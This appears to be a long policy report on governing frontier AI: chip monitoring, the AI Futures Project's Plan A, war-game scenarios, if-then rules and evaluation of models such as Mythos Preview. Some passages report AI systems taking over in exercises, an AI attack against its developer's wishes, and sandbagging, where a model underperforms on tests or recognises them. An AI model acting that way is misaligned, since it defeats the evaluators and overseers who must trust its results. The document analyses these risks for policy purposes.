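Most importantly, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Before a dangerous model exists, governments can concentrate on a small number of very large sites, but afterwards they would have to watch almost every cluster. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training leaves copies on many machines. Even an honest government therefore couldn't prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

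Barnett also thinks there would be no reliable warning before a point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. In the earlier worked example about whether to wait, losing an option would count as a harm from delay, and it could easily be the largest one.

But people can't show that the point of no return is near if they can't see it. The same reasoning would have supported early action ten years ago, and it will still support it ten years from now unless someone finds a way to measure how close that point is.

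The recommendations are also mild compared with the problem Barnett describes. Barnett wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop devices that monitor chips, track AI capabilities, and talk to rival countries. None of this would stop algorithms from improving, which Barnett calls almost impossible to reverse. Most of the recommendations are forms of monitoring, including mandatory reports on capabilities and perhaps resident inspectors at AI companies.

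A few of the measures go further. New chips would work only while they reported their location, and governments would discourage direct sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. That would give the cloud companies more power over everyone else. Location reporting is still the best example of a measure that can't wait, because a government can't easily add it to millions of chips after they have shipped.

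### Finding faults by writing the plan out

Slogans such as "proceed carefully" and "beat China" are easy to agree with because they don't specify who has to do what next year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, recommends writing out what would happen if a government followed a proposal. In Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, he calls this "scenario scrutiny" and says that many ambitious plans fail it. He would also like officials to hold war games, in which someone is assigned to make the plan fail.

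He says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that his group has run about 100 such exercises. Most start a few months before AI fully automates AI research. About ten started with the United States and China already wanting a deal, and these went much better on average. In one that failed, the two countries limited computing power without opening up the research. Few people could study the models, so safety work made little progress. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and the AI systems took over. In another exercise, the safety research succeeded, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

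The failed game about computing power is useful because it shows that a country can spend years slowing AI and be no better prepared at the end, a problem that is easy to miss in the slogan "slow down." The exercises are much weaker evidence of how likely such outcomes are, because the organizers choose the starting point and the person playing the AI systems decides whether those systems are hostile. Some of the games were also research for the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, which helps explain why they tend to resemble it.

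A long scenario can also be too persuasive, because each added event makes the story more vivid but less likely to come true as a whole. The blogger Zvi fairly responds in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that a future with no unlikely events is even less likely. Readers can therefore use a scenario to look for weak points without expecting it to come true.

Another limit is that planners can ignore the flaws an exercise reveals, as happened in Kokotajlo's own favorite example. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, he says, the Japanese tested their plan in a war game, and the player on the American side ambushed the Japanese fleet from the north. The planners dismissed this and kept the plan because they believed the Americans didn't know they were coming. The Americans did know, and they did much the same thing in the real battle.

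### The politics of small requests

Supporters of monitoring often ask for modest measures because they expect little opposition. Leicht thinks this can be bad politics. An advocate who calls AI the riskiest thing that has ever happened, and then asks for a reporting requirement, makes the problem sound much bigger than the solution. Politicians who want to lead on an issue usually want to offer voters an answer. Leicht suspects opponents of the federal moratorium would have had an easier fight if they could have said what laws they wanted instead.

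After some readers objected, Leicht agreed that many supporters prefer the smallest agenda. But he still thought the politicians who draft bills and draw attention to the issue need something larger to promote.

California's experience is some evidence against this view. After the governor vetoed SB 1047, its sponsor, Scott Wiener, championed the more modest SB 53, which became law. But SB 53 may have passed because the fight over SB 1047 had made it look moderate, and a single case can't show whether that is why.

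Leicht's bigger difficulty is that he has no plan to offer, because he thinks nobody knows enough yet to write one. Politicians may well need a comprehensive plan, but that doesn't mean a good one exists. He advises advocates to go back to designing policy rather than rush what they have into law.

### What Plan A proposes

The AI Futures Project tried to design a detailed plan. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that six people wrote it, including Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen. They call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In their scenario, the plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo defines superintelligence as AI that is better than the best humans at everything, and also faster and cheaper.

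The scenario's next president has five main options:

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Lets its companies race as fast as they can |
| C | Slows down by a few months, but keeps its lead over China |
| B | Slows down a little and also holds China back, for example by sabotage |
| A | Makes a deal with China to develop AI slowly and openly |
| S | Makes a deal with China to shut advanced AI development down |

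The president chooses Plan A, and events then unfold roughly as follows:

| Date | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes an AI transparency law, which changes little |
| 2028 | AI is the main issue in the presidential election |
| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal and pause AI development for about six months while they set up monitoring |
| Early 2030s | Companies resume training under a limit on capabilities that both countries raise together |
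| Mid-2030s | AI reaches the level of top human experts, and the countries hold it there |
| 2036–2037 | Only 8% of Americans have jobs; the rest live well on a payment from the government |
| 2040 | After years of safety research, much of it by AI, the countries allow superintelligence |

This is a slowdown only by comparison with the authors' expectations. They think the economy could double every year.

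The plan assumes that American leaders have good judgment, while other governments act in their own interest. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the plan, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* why China might agree to it. China's leaders have similar fears about losing control, and they are behind, so an enforced tie would improve their position. The two countries don't have to trust each other, but they do have to let each other's inspectors in. In the authors' sketches of the other plans, negotiations fail because the United States won't allow inspectors in.

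The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5% to 20%. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's own figure was 18%, up from 15% before the attack on Hugging Face. Even if countries adopt the plan, he thinks it has roughly a 15% chance of ending in total catastrophe. He recommends it because he considers the alternatives worse.

### A plan built on visibility

Much of Plan A is about seeing what other people are doing. It divides data centers into two kinds. Some only serve customers, and what people ask their chatbots stays as private as it is now. The others do research and training, and they publish nearly everything except the model weights and some of the data, so anyone could see how a company trained its model and what values it tried to give the model.

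This "total research transparency", as the authors call it, lets each government check that the other is keeping the deal and lets outside scientists find mistakes that an official might miss. It also helps smaller companies and other countries catch up, which the authors want because they fear a monopoly. Kokotajlo says transparency is the fundamental thing the two countries agree on, and they argue about everything else case by case.

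The two governments also need to know where computing power is. According to Astral Codex Ten, the authors estimate that the governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because large data centers are hard to hide and manufacturers keep customer records. New chips would go only to sites that both countries can inspect. Kokotajlo estimates that the monitoring hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, and later perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data center.

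Not all of Kokotajlo's co-authors were convinced that research had to be completely open. Some thought more normal auditing would probably be enough, but Kokotajlo didn't trust the auditors. A secret project could copy whatever research is public. The authors very roughly guess that about two-thirds of new algorithmic progress would leak under their proposal, compared with about 14% if researchers and auditors had to stay inside sealed sites. They accept the leaks because they worry more about governments approving a dangerous model by mistake than about secret projects.

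The short-term requests look even more like a monitoring agenda. Kokotajlo wants governments to track chips, hire AI experts, protect whistleblowers and make developers say more about how they train their models. The main exception is a limit on research computing, which might, for example, require a company to use 80% of its computing power for customers and 20% for research and development.

Besides monitoring, Plan A forbids AI systems from rapidly improving themselves and stops progress altogether when safety research falls behind. But without monitoring, neither country could tell whether the other was obeying those rules. The most detailed plan therefore depends heavily on monitoring, which is hard to explain if monitoring and detailed plans are rival approaches.

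### If the technology develops differently

A plan this specific depends on many guesses about AI. Some parts would survive a wrong guess, but others would not.

| If this happens | What fails | The authors' answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates its own research before 2029 | The deal comes too late | Start limiting research at home now |
| A new method needs little computing power | Tracking chips no longer reveals dangerous projects | The plan also slows work on algorithms |
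| Developers learn to train models in data centers built for customers | Dangerous training can happen in private | Slow connections between chips would make that very inefficient |
| Expert-level AI quickly leads to superintelligence | The long pause in the mid-2030s | Keep those systems in guarded sites and watch everything they do |
| AI progress stalls by itself | The plan delays useful products for little benefit | Alexander says that he would then be wrong about everything |

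The timing problem is the most serious, because Kokotajlo himself expects it. His median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, and the scenario's deal comes in 2029. On his estimate, there is about an even chance that the plan would begin too late to prevent full automation. He now says the scenario should have started with American regulation and then moved on to China. American regulation would be easier to begin quickly, and he thinks China would take an American offer more seriously if American companies had already accepted limits.

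Plan A is also sensitive to better algorithms. Kokotajlo guesses that research goes about three times as fast with ten times the computing power, and about ten times as fast with a hundred times the computing power. Speed then grows with roughly the square root of computing power. A secret project with the missing 1.5% of chips would run at

√0.015 ≈ 0.12

of full speed, so work that takes a year with all the chips would take it about eight years. The authors' own estimate for a secret project to reach an intelligence explosion is more than a decade. But if better algorithms made each hidden chip ten times as useful, the same work would take only about two and a half years. These figures are very rough, but they show why the plan has to slow research as well as count chips.

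Some readers think the plan doesn't slow research enough. One commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement wants to stop researchers from sharing new methods at all, since most progress in AI has come from people giving their ideas away. An author replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe, but was open to it if there were enough political will. Another commenter would rather heavily restrict the supply of chips and let work on algorithms continue, and thinks this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years.

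A reader of Zvi's survey doubts the mid-2030s pause because they expect millions of expert-level AI systems to produce superintelligence within a few years, despite the treaty. The plan relies on monitoring to prevent that, so the pause can work only if the monitoring does. By contrast, a commenter on Astral Codex Ten wishes the authors had spent more time on a world in which AI self-improvement stalls. That complaint is reasonable, since the plan would reorganize the world's chip industry.

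### What happens if the deal breaks down

The best-known criticism comes from Tom Davidson of Forethought, whose *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds large wooden structures inside. Countries keep adding data centers during the slowdown, so if the deal collapses, they can race with far more computing power than they had at the start. A hundredfold increase would shorten a one-year race to superintelligence to about five weeks, by Kokotajlo's rule of thumb.

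The paper addresses this problem by proposing "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would have switches that could destroy the other's new data centers. If neither side trusted the switches, the United States could build its data centers in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada. In a conflict, each could easily seize the other's sites, so the owners would destroy their chips first. The hope is that countries would lose computers but avoid a war.

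This would deal with the extra chips but not the extra knowledge. Companies would have been publishing new methods for years, including some that the governments had banned as too dangerous to use. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that a country leaving the deal could adopt all of them almost at once. Nobody can destroy a published idea, so the world would not return to where it had been. Kokotajlo thinks the world would still be no worse off than without a deal, because scientists would have learned more about safety in the meantime. That depends on whether safety research had advanced further than the banned methods, which nobody can know in advance.

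The plan also has surprisingly little detail on how the two governments would settle disagreements. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that it gives many details about how each country regulates its companies but no procedure for deciding together what to prohibit. Countries would reasonably want one before they let a rival cripple their economies. Kokotajlo expects the governments to bargain, threaten and plead at first, and to develop a more formal process later. This may be realistic, but it leaves a central part of the plan unspecified, so even a very detailed scenario can lack detail where it is most needed.

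Richard Ngo, another critic, worries that the scenario reinforces the idea of a race with China. He would rather reject that idea than work within it, because a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything. Kokotajlo says Ngo may be right. He used the language of a race because he thinks people in Washington see the problem that way.

A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement suggests that the US government might take over the AI companies, a possibility the main options leave out. The plan tries to prevent a monopoly by spreading advanced AI across several countries. But that takes years, and a president who had just won an election by promising to do something about AI might not wait.

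### How well the authors have predicted so far

Plan A deserves more attention if the people who wrote it are good at forecasting. Their main public forecasting record is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. The scores below all come from people who worked on *AI 2027*, so they may be generous.

| Forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|
| AI coding agents take off in early 2026 | Alexander counts this as correct |
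| Hacking is the first AI skill to matter in world politics, and governments step in | Largely correct, given the American controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 |
| The length of coding tasks that AI can do grows faster than exponentially | Apparently correct, but the main test became too easy to tell |
| The leading AI company wins over the US government | Wrong so far; the administration has been tougher than Kokotajlo expected |
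| No very serious case of AI acting against its developer's wishes in 2026 | Wrong; Kokotajlo calls the Hugging Face attack worse than anything in the scenario for that year |
| AI fully automates AI research in 2027 | Still open, but later than Kokotajlo now expects |

The second forecast comes from Alexander's own commentary at the time. In it, Alexander also expected governments to restrict open models, but in the United States there have so far been only calls to ban certain uses.

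This record is impressive on the general direction of events but much less reliable on dates. According to Lawfare's interview, Kokotajlo's median estimate for automated AI research was 2027 when he started writing the scenario, 2028 when he published it, 2030 in late 2025, and 2028 again by August 2026. Forecasters should revise their estimates as the evidence changes, but a law that set its deadlines by his 2027 estimate would have needed rewriting at least twice. The failed 2025 forecast about AI and scientific discovery was also partly his.

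### Plans to enact and plans to keep ready

A government can pass a detailed plan into law or keep it ready in case of a crisis. Alexander presents Plan A as a plan to keep ready. He cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that people who already have a plausible plan then get their way. Kokotajlo prefers the saying that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". He expects any success to come from improvising, and thinks people improvise better after working through the possibilities.

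Mistakes matter less in a plan kept for future use than in a law. Its writers can revise it every month without asking a legislature, and it only has to be better than what officials would think of under pressure. The American export controls of June 2026 suggest that this is not hard to do. Going out of date also matters less for such a plan, provided that somebody keeps updating it.

Scenario scrutiny fits this kind of plan best because it is a way of finding mistakes, which is of little use once a plan is hard to change. Kokotajlo changed his mind about the order of domestic and international action within weeks of publishing Plan A. If Congress had passed the plan in July, correcting it would have required another act of Congress.

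The argument about biased evidence supports enacting only the duties to document and report now. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify postponing stricter rules. It is less clear whether Leicht's political argument supports enacting rules now. Politicians could not campaign on a confidential crisis plan, so they would need a public one. But once they had promised it to voters, they would be under pressure to enact it whether or not it was ready.

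*The Closing Window* gives the best reason to carry out some parts of a plan early. They take too long to start in an emergency. If the United States and China agreed to Plan A tomorrow, they could send people to unplug the chips and check that they were cold, but businesses could no longer use them. Kokotajlo estimates that a crash program to build monitored data centers would take 6 to 18 months. If monitoring devices were already in place, many existing data centers could keep serving customers. A government that isn't ready to adopt Plan A could still pay for those devices now and require them in new data centers once they work.

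## Can rules be written to change with the technology?

A law could require monitoring devices once the devices work, so lawmakers could set the requirement now without having to guess when that will be. Other designs leave the details to an agency, inspectors or the companies. Governments have tried most of these designs, in AI or in older industries, and each has a typical way of failing.

### Definitions that an agency can update

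A legislature can write a duty and let an agency decide whom it covers. The EU did this with its compute threshold, which the European Commission updates by "delegated act", according to its *Article 51* page. The Commission writes these acts itself, and they take effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, normally within three months.

That is quick by EU standards, but the threshold was still unchanged in late July 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also wanted the threshold revised and a rebuttal mechanism added. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, the Commission's own research center has proposed a different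 indicator, the number of people who use a model. Each option would help some companies and burden others, and a fast procedure doesn't make it easier to choose between them.

An agency can also update only what the legislature left open. Winter and Bullock point out that the Commission can't change the Act's focus on models, so it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one with its own duties.

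California's SB 53 leaves even less room for later changes. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after, according to a California Legislature analysis. But Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the department can only make recommendations, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. A California Assembly (2025) analysis lists the removal of that power among the changes made to satisfy opponents.

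SB 53's definition of a frontier model is an obvious subject for the department's first review. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. On those figures, most of the year's models from a leading developer fall outside that definition.

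### Rules aimed at large companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose avoiding the problem by regulating companies. Their sample wording for a law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. They expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do.

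Spending is also easier to define than training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether a developer should count the computing power it used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run that crashed. Two states could answer differently, and the same model would then be covered in only one of them.

Frontier AI is more like banking than medicine in how its risks change. American law regulates drugs mostly one product at a time, because a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through something the company does later. A bank's products, by contrast, can become risky overnight if the bank gets careless. AI models can also become riskier after release, because developers keep updating them and attackers keep finding new ways around the safeguards. Some dangers don't come from a model. For example, a spy on the staff could steal a research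 secret or sabotage a company's safety systems.

A company-based law can also avoid defining a "new model". A covered developer might have to report at regular intervals on any major new capability in anything it is training, storing or using, and report big decisions in between. SB 53's revenue test goes partway toward this approach, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want to base coverage on research spending.

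A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already deal with this trick in banking and labor law, and it would be easy to spot among the five to ten American firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan count at the frontier. The more serious weakness is that small developers may eventually build dangerous models too. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate them.

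### Duties that leave the method open

A law can require a company to control a risk and let the company decide how. Winter and Bullock call this a management-based approach, and the EU's code for general-purpose models relies heavily on it. Anthropic limited Mythos to vetted partners, a kind of staged access that the EU's guidance suggests, according to Mondaq.

Britain has used this approach for offshore oil since the Piper Alpha platform burned in 1988, killing 167 people. Each operator must write a safety case for its installation, and the regulator has to accept it.

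The weakness of safety cases is that a company can write a convincing one for a dangerous machine. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Officials would struggle to spot similar errors in an AI developer's safety case, because the developer understands the model much better than they do.

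### Supervisors and private evaluators

Supervision lets officials look beyond the documents. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a law that would ban certain activities, such as very large training runs, unless the company accepts supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at any level. This would in effect be a licensing system, but supervisors would hold most of their powers in reserve. At first they would mostly learn and pass on good safety practices. If they found serious risks, they could delay a launch, order changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a license.

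Banking shows both the appeal and the danger of giving supervisors discretion, which lets them delay as well as act. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had noticed many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Wills adds that supervisors may grow too deferential to companies that could offer them much higher salaries, treat companies arbitrarily, or attract hackers because of the secrets they hold.

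The EU now has some of these powers. The Commission can fine developers, evaluate models before release and restrict access to them, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office planned a "constructive dialogue" with companies. Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI wanted the office to use its powers early, because the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

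A government that can't hire enough supervisors could license private firms to check developers. The Great American AI Act draft would require these checks for large developers. Ball's version is voluntary, but would give developers that submit to a licensed private body protection from some lawsuits.

Credit-rating agencies are private firms that register with the US government and usually earn their fees from the companies whose bonds they rate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed. An AI evaluator that needs repeat business from developers has the same reason to be lenient. A government could reduce this pressure by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a fee on developers, but it would still need officials who can recognize a bad evaluation.

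### Expiry and review dates

A review clause requires someone to reconsider a law on a set date, while an expiry clause ends the law on that date unless the legislature renews it. SB 53 has a review clause that requires a yearly report, which the legislature can ignore. The federal draft's block on state laws would expire after three years, so its supporters would have to persuade Congress to renew it.

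An expiry date removes outdated rules, but it can also remove useful ones. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about hacking threats. It expired at the end of September 2025, while Congress was deadlocked over the budget, and stayed lapsed for about six weeks even though Congress had not decided that it was useless.

Expiry dates suit emergency powers and strict limits better than reporting duties. If a temporary ban lapses by accident, the legislature can pass another one, but if a reporting duty lapses for a year, the missing reports can't easily be recovered.

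### How an if-then rule works

American stock exchanges have an if-then rule. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020. The rule works well because everyone can see the index, nobody has to make a judgment, and the halt is short.

Frontier AI has no index like this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in November 2026. Developers would agree on a series of limits and cross each one only after showing that they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On November 30 the company's leaders adopted the idea and said the first limit should focus on monitoring, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

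To decide when a model had reached a limit, developers would use perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. If the model gave the correct next piece of text a probability *p*, its loss on that piece is −log *p*. Averaging over many pieces gives the pre-training loss *L*, and

perplexity = e^*L*.

A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR who considers perplexity a better guide than training compute, because much of the recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. A better algorithm lowers perplexity even if the developer uses no more chips, so this trigger would not become outdated as algorithms improve, whereas a compute threshold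 does.

It has a different blind spot. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pre-training loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. IT之家 reports the figures he used, which compare loss with Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
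|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also warns that such a limit would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which can train a model to earn rewards in unwanted ways. He works for a competitor of OpenAI, but the figures are hard to dispute. He prefers to combine several measures, including general capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors inside companies.

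Pachocki accepts that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare across companies. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. OpenAI also left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. It has proposed a promise between companies, and a law would have to be more specific.

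### A specimen rule

The invented rule below shows how much a legislature would have to specify. The rule's test comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which describes asking novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without.

| Part of the rule | What it says |
|---|---|
| Who must test | Any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research, every six months and before any major release |
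| Trigger | The model raises novices' success rate in the simulation by 20 percentage points or more |
| Measurement | A licensed evaluator tests at least 100 people with the model and 100 without it, using harmless materials and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. The trigger counts as met unless the whole 95% range is below 20 points |
| Decision-maker | The head of the national testing office rules within 14 days and publishes the reasons. A company can appeal, but the ruling applies in the meantime |
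| Consequence | The company may not release the weights. It may offer the model to the public only if a second trial, with safeguards on, stays below the trigger |
| Missing results | If the company has no valid result by the deadline, the consequence applies anyway |
| Expiry | Each restriction ends after a year unless the office renews it |

Suppose 12 of the 100 people without the model succeed, and 31 of the 100 with it. The increase is 19 points, just under the trigger. But the margin of error is

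1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 100) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 points either way, so the true increase could be anywhere from 8 to 30. A rule based on the best estimate alone would let the model through. The specimen rule would restrict it, because the range extends above 20.

The evaluator would need about 500 people in each group to shrink the margin to five points. A trial that size is expensive, but the rule gives a company with a safe model a reason to pay for it, since a larger trial is more likely to clear the model. If regulators had to prove the danger, a company would benefit from small, inconclusive trials.

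### Objections to if-then rules

Leicht thinks if-then rules are elegant in theory but work very badly in practice. Companies can't plan around a vague trigger, such as the judgment of an expert panel. The EU avoided this uncertainty by giving its high-risk rules fixed dates instead of tying them to the technical standards. The European Commission had asked for those standards by April 2025 and then by August 2025, but only one had appeared by October 2026.

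The specimen rule reduces the uncertainty with a number, a two-week deadline and published reasons. Some uncertainty remains because someone still has to decide whether a simulation is realistic enough. But it would mainly affect a few large companies with models near the trigger, and they can afford lawyers and early tests.

Leicht's second complaint is that companies can game a precise trigger. A developer could train a model for the test or, worse, make it underperform deliberately, which is known as sandbagging. Evaluators can make this harder by keeping the tasks secret and changing them. They can also train the model briefly on similar tasks, which can bring out hidden abilities. None of these methods is foolproof, especially if a model recognizes the test without its developer's help.

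Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a trigger based on danger can also discourage companies from looking for danger. The specimen rule addresses this by requiring companies to test based on how much they spend. The test result affects only what happens next, so a company can't escape the rule by not looking for danger.

Leicht also thinks politicians get little credit for a law that does nothing yet. This is the easiest objection to answer, because a rule can require testing immediately and delay only the restrictions. Limits are also easier to campaign on now than when Leicht wrote in 2025. OpenAI's leaders have asked for them, and on the same day Amodei called for a law requiring independent testing, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

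A greater political danger is that lawmakers will override the rule once its trigger is met. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that would cut Medicare payments to doctors whenever spending grew too fast. The formula produced one cut, in 2002, and Congress then overrode it 17 times before abolishing it in 2015. An AI company with a valuable product waiting for release would lobby at least as hard as the doctors did. Letting the company avoid the restriction by proving that its safeguards work might reduce the pressure to repeal the rule, but it might just move that pressure onto the evaluator.

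### Accountability, courts and experts

Most of these designs give more power to unelected officials. Winter and Bullock suggest limiting this by restricting how much authority a legislature hands over. In the specimen rule, for example, the head of the testing office decides whether a model has met the trigger but can't change the 20-point figure. That protects companies from an overreaching official, but it also lets the figure go out of date.

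The US Supreme Court has made it harder for federal agencies to stretch their powers. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Congress can still expressly tell an agency to define a term such as "frontier model", but an agency would have a weak case for claiming control of frontier AI under a vague or old statute. A flexible American law therefore has to be quite detailed about who may change which parts of it.

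Flexible duties also need officials who can judge whether a company's methods are sound and its safety case is convincing, which takes more expertise than checking whether it filed a form on time. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission had sent formal requests to more than 30 providers by September, so the unit has roughly one person per provider.

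### The case against future-proofing

In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson argues that lawmakers should mostly stop trying to write rules that change with the technology. He describes a pattern, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at a technology, then fear it, then regulate it. The new rules tend to protect established companies, because those companies have the most to gain from shaping them. Legislators also can't gather the detailed, changing knowledge that good rules need. Handing the job to an agency doesn't solve this, because rulemaking can require so much procedure that agencies stop updating their rules. The EU's unchanged threshold looks like an example, although politics may explain it better than procedure.

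Dickinson prefers existing general law, such as the rules on contracts, crime and compensation for harm. Judges adapt it case by case, after they have seen what happened. Its advantages are that nobody has to define a frontier model to sue a company that carelessly caused damage, and that it applies to small and large developers alike.

But courts usually act after the harm. That is tolerable for a faulty chatbot but much less so for an epidemic, when the company may not have enough money to compensate the victims. General law may also depend on the technology more than it seems to. Leicht notes that liability fits ordinary products much more easily than AI agents, because it is hard to divide responsibility between an agent's developer and its user. Dickinson's argument is a good reason to keep general law under any new scheme, but a less convincing reason to rely on it alone for the rare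 disasters that a lawsuit can't repair.

### What happens if monitoring fails?

These designs need different amounts of information. Company-based coverage needs only financial records, and an expiry date needs nothing beyond the date itself. Supervisors need information about what a model can do, and so does anyone applying if-then rules.

| Design | If officials can't see what models can do |
|---|---|
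| Agency-updated definitions | The agency updates them blindly or not at all |
| Company-based coverage | Still identifies the big spenders; misses cheap, dangerous models |
| Open-ended duties to manage risk | Careful companies still comply; officials can't identify the others |
| Supervision | Supervisors have powers but don't know when to use them |
| Licensed private evaluators | Can fill the gap if they have independent access to the models |
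| Expiry dates | Still force a decision, though a badly informed one |
| If-then rules | The trigger never fires, or fires at the wrong time |
| General liability law | Still works after harm, if victims can prove the cause |

If-then rules are the most exposed to failures in monitoring, but lawmakers can choose what happens when information is missing. Under an ordinary trigger, a company that blocks or delays a test stays free to release its model. Under the specimen rule, a missing result has the same effect as a bad one, so the company has a reason to let the evaluators in. The rule still doesn't protect against a test that happens on schedule but wrongly finds a dangerous model safe.

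## When is there enough evidence to move from monitoring to binding rules?

In June 2026 Dario Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was already enough evidence for binding rules. He defends transparency laws as the right choice while the risks were unclear. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or misbehave on its own, but it didn't know what form those dangers would take or how to test for them. A detailed law would probably have created a lot of low-value paperwork and missed the worst risks. He had seen this with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that matter very little can end up taking 95% of the effort, even though a company can rewrite its own policy more quickly than a government can change a law.

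His main example of what has changed is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at hacking. He now wants rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would have to check the most advanced models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release.

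### What Mythos Preview showed

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, which are working code that takes advantage of a flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

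They also ran both models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash each could cause on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and got no higher. Mythos Preview reached the top step, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. It also found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The whole OpenBSD search cost less than $20,000.

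Anthropic also said that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the company had extrapolated this from 198 reports that people had checked by hand. That was a fair complaint in April, though the Firefox result didn't depend on the extrapolation. By November 2, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings from Anthropic's models and confirmed 94.2% of them as real, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026). The dashboard covers other Claude models too, and a real flaw isn't necessarily serious, but the sample is no longer small.

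Monitoring laws did little to reveal any of this. California's SB 53 had been in force for three months when Anthropic announced the model. The law requires a report on a new model but lets the developer choose the tests, so Anthropic could probably have complied without publishing a count of working exploits. The company also decided on its own to give the model only to selected partners at first. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at writing exploits was one of the main reasons.

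Amodei expected transparency to supply the evidence for stricter laws. That evidence did emerge, but from a company that wanted to publish it. A more secretive developer might have revealed much less.

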